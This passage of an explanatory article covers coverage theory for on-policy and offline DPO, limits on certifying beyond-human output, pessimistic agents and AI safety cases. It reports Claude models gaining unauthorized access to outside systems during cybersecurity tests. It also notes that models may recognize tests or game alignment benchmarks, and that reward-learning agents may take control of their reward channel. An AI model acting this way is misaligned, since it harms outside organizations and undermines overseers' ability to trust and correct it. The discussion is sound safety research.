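The hard case has a single prompt and a reference policy that rarely gives some of the responses that matter. This lower bound, like the one from Zhu and colleagues, shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

On-policy DPO learns faster because each round can improve the coverage of the next. The squared error after a round is proportional to the coverage coefficient of the policy that generated the responses, divided by the number of comparisons. A policy closer to the target has better coverage, so its comparisons reduce the error further.

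In the illustration below, the coefficient at distance $r$ takes its largest possible value, $e^{2r}$, and each round's squared error is 0.005 times the coefficient.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

By the same formula, a learner that always sampled from the reference policy would need about 330 batches instead of four to get this close. The theorem requires large batches because, with batches a fifth of the size, the formula gives a distance of 3.2 after the first round and so no longer proves any progress.

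Kim and colleagues summarize the advantage as a contrast between total samples of order $C/\varepsilon^2$ for offline learning and $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for on-policy learning, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired error. Their full result for on-policy learning, up to constants and logarithms, is

$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

High accuracy therefore still requires a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but without the factor $C$. If $C$ is 10,000, $R$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the offline formula gives 100 million comparisons and the on-policy formula gives 250,000.

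Training in rounds doesn't make up for a starting policy that never produces the responses that matter, because the first batch comes from that policy and must contain on the order of $C$ comparisons. If beyond-human responses are one in a million and share no features with the rest, the first batch needs millions of comparisons.

To avoid this, Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution instead of from the policy. They design the distribution before training so that its responses vary in every direction of the feature space. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on $C$. However, the features have to be known, and computing the distribution as described requires a separate calculation for every possible prompt.

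The theorems also assume that labels exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula for the true reward. If the labeller's preferences differ from the true reward, the policy converges to those preferences instead.

### The experiments of Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues used reward models instead of human labellers in their experiments. They trained a small Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, and its win rate, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, rose over five rounds of on-policy DPO. With offline DPO, trained for five epochs on the first round's comparisons, the win rate levelled off early and then fell. The on-policy run had five times as many labels, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better coverage from that of more data.

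They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for general chat and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives the win rate adjusted for response length.

| Policy | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.2% | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 37.6% | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 41.0% | 43.2% |
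| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 43.5% | 45.4% |

On-policy DPO did better than offline DPO, but by much less than one might expect from the factors in the theorem. Offline DPO was slightly better on some other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, where it scored 57.2 to on-policy DPO's 55.5.

### When feedback on the policy's own responses helps

Feedback on a policy's own responses isn't always better than a fixed dataset. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to train a student model from an expert model. In the offline method, the student imitates a fixed set of the expert's responses. In the online method, the student generates its own responses and is given the probability that the expert would have generated each one.

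Offline imitation was enough when the student could represent the expert's policy. The expert was a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the student was the original model, which then learned to imitate the expert. On arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, the offline student matched the expert, and online imitation was neither better nor faster.

The case for online learning is stronger when the student can't represent the expert's policy. Suppose the expert nearly always solves problems by a method the student can't follow, and uses one the student could follow only once in 100 responses. The data then contain few examples the student can learn from. Zhang and colleagues prove that any offline learner's average loss on some problem of this kind is at least a constant times

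$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of expert responses, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies available to the student, and $C$ is the largest density ratio between the student's best policy and the expert, here 100.

Online feedback avoids this shortage because the expert can assess the student's own attempts. But it works only if the expert's probabilities rank the student's options in roughly the same order as the true reward. The expert can have other preferences, such as one for short answers, as long as they don't lead the student to choose a worse policy.

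In an experiment with two teachers of the same size, online imitation of one raised a student's average score on the AIME mathematics competition from 25.0% to 32.8%, while imitation of the other raised it only to 27.1%.

### Gaps that later data don't fill

One result seems to contradict the idea that new data can make up for gaps in old data. In *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data* (Zhang and Zanette, 2023), a learner uses an offline dataset to plan how it will explore a task with many steps. It then carries out this plan without revising it, and computes its final policy from the results. The bound on its loss has two parts:

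$$\text{loss} \;\lesssim\; \frac{H|S|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{H^4|S|}{N}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, $K$ is the number of new attempts and $N$ is the size of the offline dataset. The sum measures how well the offline data, with distribution $\mu$, cover the situations and actions that the comparator $\pi$ reaches. The first part shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, but the second doesn't.

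The second part remains because of how the learner plans. If the old data contain too few examples of an action leading to some situation, the learner treats that step as a dead end with no reward. It therefore avoids parts of the task it can't navigate, but it may never find a much better policy that goes through them. A different fixed plan, such as acting at random, might eventually find that policy, but could need exponentially many attempts.

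On-policy DPO isn't subject to this limit, because it revises its policy after every round and Kim and colleagues treat each response as a single action in their theory. Zhang and Zanette's bound becomes less restrictive when there is only one step. If their learner starts with no data, it tries every first action equally often and eventually finds the one with the highest immediate reward. A language model can't practically try every possible response, so its starting policy's coverage still matters.

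*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) shows that multi-step learners can also benefit from new data when the offline dataset misses some of the situations that the best policy visits. Its three-stage method provably does better than offline learning with the same number of samples.

Even if a poor exploration plan caused the learner to miss the best policy, 1,000 new comparisons still measure how good its final policy is.

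### Whether the labeller can tell which output is better

Every certificate and improvement described here depends on whether the labeller can tell which output is better. If a policy's response is better on every prompt, but the labeller recognizes this only 24% of the time and otherwise guesses, the expected win rate is 62%. The certificate is still valid but greatly understates the policy's advantage.

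Systematic labelling mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If labellers prefer confident answers and the policy has learned to sound confident, the 62% measures how persuasive the policy is. Training in rounds makes this worse, because each round moves the policy closer to what the labellers reward.

The same applies to counting failures. If a labeller notices only half of them, 1,000 trials without a reported failure show that the true rate is below about 0.6%, not 0.3%. A labeller who notices none would report no failures for any policy. Developers can estimate the detection rate by mixing in responses with known failures, but these may be easier to spot than the ones the policy produces, because someone has already identified them.

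## Judging what follows for systems beyond human ability

The coverage results can seem to show that human preferences can't *align* AI systems that outperform people, meaning make them do what people want without serious harm. The argument from coverage has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Guarantees for preference training reach only policies that the data cover.
2. Human preference data don't cover beyond-human output.
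3. So preference training can't align systems that produce such output.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because the premises are about what theorists can prove and the conclusion is about what training can produce. The argument needs a ceiling theorem, a proof that every policy trained on data without beyond-human output stays below some value. The minimax lower bounds don't supply one, because they describe the worst case, and an algorithm may still do well on the problem at hand. Penalizing distance from the reference policy does cap the trained policy's value, but a developer can loosen that cap by changing the training settings, so it doesn't support a claim about preference training in general.

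The first premise is also ambiguous, since it is true of comparators but not of the learned policy. The guarantee is the same whether the learned policy writes like an average person or better than anyone alive.

### Who wrote the responses and who labelled them

The second premise confuses two roles. People label human preference data, but a model usually generates the responses. People can often recognize a response that they couldn't have written, for example by running a program or timing a factory schedule. Whether the data cover beyond-human output therefore depends on both the source of the responses and the labellers' judgement:

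| Source of the responses | Labellers can tell which response is better | Labellers can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote all of them | The density ratio is infinite, so coverage must come from features that the labelled responses share with better ones | The labels carry no information about beyond-human quality |
| A model wrote them, and some are beyond-human | The data can cover beyond-human output | The density ratio is finite, but the labels carry no information about beyond-human quality |

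The premise holds when labellers can't tell, but it may be false when they can, even if people wrote every response. Whether it holds for a particular system depends on the starting model, the dataset and the task, so a developer has to check it and can't infer it from the labellers being human.

Labellers also don't need to be good at recognizing the better response. If they pick it 55% of the time, the majority of about 270 independent labels is right 95% of the time. At 73%, about ten labels are enough. Less accurate labellers need to provide more labels, but their labels are useless only if they can't recognize the better response at all.

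### What nobody can prove offline

A weaker conclusion still holds. If the data never include a certain kind of response, and nothing links its reward to the rewards of labelled responses, then nobody can prove from the data alone that a policy which mostly gives such responses is good.

To see why, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the policy give responses of this kind with probability $q$. The data are equally probable whether these responses are all worth 1 or all worth 0. In the second case the policy is worth at most $1-q$, so a lower bound that is valid in both cases satisfies

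$$J^-(\pi) \le 1 - q,$$

except with the small probability of error that the developer has accepted. If the policy gives such responses 90% of the time, nobody can certify a value above 0.1 for it, even if its true value is 0.99.

New labels on the policy's own responses remove this limit, as does an assumption that links the rewards, such as the linear reward in the example with a correct calculation and a clear explanation.

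The derivation doesn't depend on human ability, so it applies equally to routine work. A language model rarely repeats a labelled response word for word, so without some link between the rewards of different responses, nobody could certify its summaries of news articles either. Developers accept such a link for ordinary output because they have seen a lot of similar output and can check it. For output beyond human ability, the link has to extend further from the labelled responses, and fewer people can check whether it still holds.

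The disagreement is therefore about how far human judgements generalize. In weak-to-strong experiments, models have outperformed their supervisors, which suggests that what they learn can carry over to cases the supervisors get wrong. But the researchers had correct answers to check against. Overoptimization experiments give a reason for doubt, because reward models extend simple patterns, such as a preference for longer answers, well past the point where people would agree.

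### A ceiling set by the raters

In a 2025 essay on what they call the era of experience, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for a ceiling on grounds other than coverage. They write that language models usually learn from "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges whether an agent's action is good. According to *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". The article *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit* quotes their reason, which is that the agent can't discover better strategies that the human rater underappreciates.

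An invented example shows where this ceiling lies:

| Strategy | Actual result | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|
| The best one that people use | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A new one whose merit raters can see | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A new one that raters mistake for an error | 0.95 | 0.40 |

A policy that maximizes the raters' scores uses the second strategy. More labels from the same raters wouldn't change this, even if they labeled the policy's own responses, because they rank the third strategy last. So Silver and Sutton are right that raters can limit a policy. But the limit in this example is 0.80 rather than 0.60, because it depends on what raters can recognize, not on what people can do.

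*A ceiling for human expertise* describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Its first choice of move matches that of human professionals at most about half the time. A professional who rated its moves one by one might mark down many strong ones, although some of the disagreements probably come from positions with several equally good moves. A rater who looked only at who won the game would not make this mistake.

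Pessimistic guarantees can't reveal this kind of ceiling, because the true reward in them is whatever the labels reflect, which excludes any quality that labellers can't perceive. In the example, the true reward is the raters' score, so a policy that uses the second strategy has zero suboptimality.

*deepmind built an ai that invents* quotes a separate claim by Silver and Sutton that imitation by itself "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence". The chess model that sometimes outplayed everyone in its training data shows that an imitator can outperform its sources, but not that it can outperform all people.

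As a remedy, they want agents to learn mainly from experience, so that the results of an action replace a rater's opinion of it. This would remove the ceiling for tasks with measurable results. It wouldn't by itself align the agent, because the measure may leave out some of the harm the agent does.

### Why a missing certificate matters

The missing certificate in the argument from coverage matters even if the policy is excellent, because a developer has to decide whether to release the policy without proof of its quality. In the two-world example, a developer who bets on the unlabelled response will either gain 0.15 or lose 0.75, and can't tell from the data which it will be.

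For alignment, a limit on how badly a system can behave matters more than how well it can perform at its best. People who rely on a system need to know how badly it might behave, and better performance on ordinary tasks may not make up for a serious harm.

The pessimistic guarantee sets a minimum on the learned policy's value. This minimum still holds if the policy surpasses every comparator that the data cover, provided that the assumptions behind the lower bounds are true. A developer who can defend those assumptions for beyond-human output therefore has a valid guarantee for a policy that exceeds human ability.

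### Averages and rare failures

The floor applies to the policy's average reward, and a high average can hide rare failures. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a policy is worth at least 0.98, up to 2% of its responses may be worthless. More generally, for any threshold $t$ below 1,

$$\text{share of responses with a reward of at most } t \;\le\; \frac{1 - J(\pi)}{1-t}.$$

The guarantee allows up to 4% of responses to have a reward of 0.5 or less. A system that answers a million prompts a day could give 20,000 worthless responses in that time without violating it. If the failures all occur on one kind of prompt, a user who wants to cause them can send only prompts of that kind.

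Pessimism doesn't protect against this, because it guards against errors in estimating the average. Suppose that a learner has precise estimates for two policies:

| Policy | Worthless responses | Reward of the other responses | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Steady | None | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A pessimistic learner picks the uneven policy. This is the right choice if a worthless response does no harm, but not if it deletes a customer's records.

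Developers could give disasters a much lower reward. If a disaster counted as −1,000, the uneven policy would be worth about −19 and the learner would reject it. But the guarantees weaken quickly as the range of rewards grows.

Comparisons also measure large reward gaps poorly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response whose reward is 10 lower than a good answer's beats it about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one whose reward is 20 lower beats it about once in 485 million. In a dataset with a few thousand such comparisons, both would almost certainly lose every time, so the labels wouldn't distinguish a bad answer from a disastrous one. Comparing the two directly would show which is worse, but not by how much. Labellers could measure the gap better with a chain of intermediate responses, each slightly worse than the one before.

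Some failures are far rarer than 2% but still serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the real internet.

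After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and the search found no other case of similar severity. The search deliberately included many transcripts with little connection to such tests, so four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, isn't a failure rate. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought internet access had been possible found three of the cases, or one in 47,000.

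These incidents show how little we can learn about rare events from an average, though they don't test pessimistic training. If the four transcripts had scored 0 and all the others 1, the average over all 481 million would still have been above 0.99999999.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A different theory gives a minimum guarantee for single events. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study an agent that acts over many steps and observes its reward directly. The agent can also ask a mentor, such as a person, to act in its place, so it isn't an offline learner.

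The agent considers many *world-models*, hypotheses about how its surroundings and rewards respond to its actions. At each step it takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 99%. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case value among these models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor, each in proportion to the probability it assigns them. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's expected value under the drawn models exceeds its own plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

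Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the world-models, that the mentor's true policy is among the mentor-models, and that observed rewards never fall below some positive amount. They prove that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty}\;\big[V_t(\text{agent}) - V_t(\text{mentor})\big] \ge 0,$$

where $V_t$ is the expected future reward from step $t$, with earlier rewards counting more. In the long run the agent's own policy is thus at least as good as the mentor's, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. As with the guarantees for preference training, the theorem sets a minimum and no maximum.

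In Cohen and Hutter's toy example, the action heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its average reward is 0.75. They prove that the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, so it outperforms its mentor.

The argument for larger gains is only informal. It is that a 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern that its observations make more than 99% likely to be real, and that people probably miss such patterns very often. The theorem doesn't give a time by which the agent catches up with its mentor, and running the agent takes far too much computation unless its set of world-models is very simple.

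The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has not yet happened and that a computer can detect within certain limits on time and memory. The set of world-models must include all those that run within similar limits. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is then at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w},$$

where $w$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model. The factor $c_E$ compares this with its initial belief in a false model that agrees with the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can refute the false model before $E$ happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it under consideration, and an action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero.

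If $w$ is 0.5, $c_E$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.9999, the bound is 2%. Reducing it to one in a million requires a $\beta$ within five billionths of 1. The bound applies to the agent's whole lifetime and doesn't average over its actions, so it is closer to what alignment needs than a high average reward. The designers only have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster, and don't have to describe it themselves.

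However, the theorem applies to good events too. A $\beta$ high enough to prevent a disaster may also prevent the first result beyond human ability, unless the mentor takes the step that completes it. As $\beta$ approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent takes only actions the mentor might take.

This doesn't restrict the agent to the mentor's average performance, because it can favour the better of the mentor's possible actions, as it does with heads. But suppose a task takes 50 steps and the mentor finds the best action at each step half the time. The mentor would get all 50 right about once in a quadrillion attempts. The agent could get them all right using only actions the mentor might take, but the complete sequence would be unprecedented, and a high enough $\beta$ would make the agent avoid the last step. In this theory, stronger protection against new kinds of harm can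 therefore also prevent new kinds of success.

Cohen and Hutter also describe a risk with any agent that learns from observed rewards. If someone types the rewards on a keyboard or a camera records them, the agent may conclude that its best plan is to take control of how its rewards are produced. Agents that learn from experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, would pose this risk too.

### Judging a system safe and showing it

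AI companies already have to decide whether systems are safe enough without a certificate of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. It argues that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The evidence includes experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

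In October, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

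A risk can be low even when the evidence that it is low is inadequate, just as a policy can be much better than anyone can prove. But METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low applies to models with limited capabilities and would not apply to a system beyond human ability.

METR made the same distinction about the risk that AI could automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's February 2026 report doesn't adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk is very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the risk from the models it covers was low, and adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

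In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

A *safety case* is meant to provide the evidence for such a judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines it as a comprehensive, structured and evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

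In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage. Researchers keep models in isolated environments, then test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use, and add protections against misuse before release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

Neither METR's review nor OpenAI's safety cases rest on theorems about pessimistic training. In a safety case, such a theorem could support the claim that a model's average reward, as labellers judge it, is above a certain level for a given mix of prompts. The developer would need other evidence that serious failures are rare enough and that safeguards would contain them.

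In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on an investigation for METR, considers companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. Good scores on alignment benchmarks, for example, may mean only that training taught the models to game them. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone tries to verify the claims. A pessimistic guarantee is more precise, but its assumptions about labellers and about how rewards generalize need the same kind of evidence.
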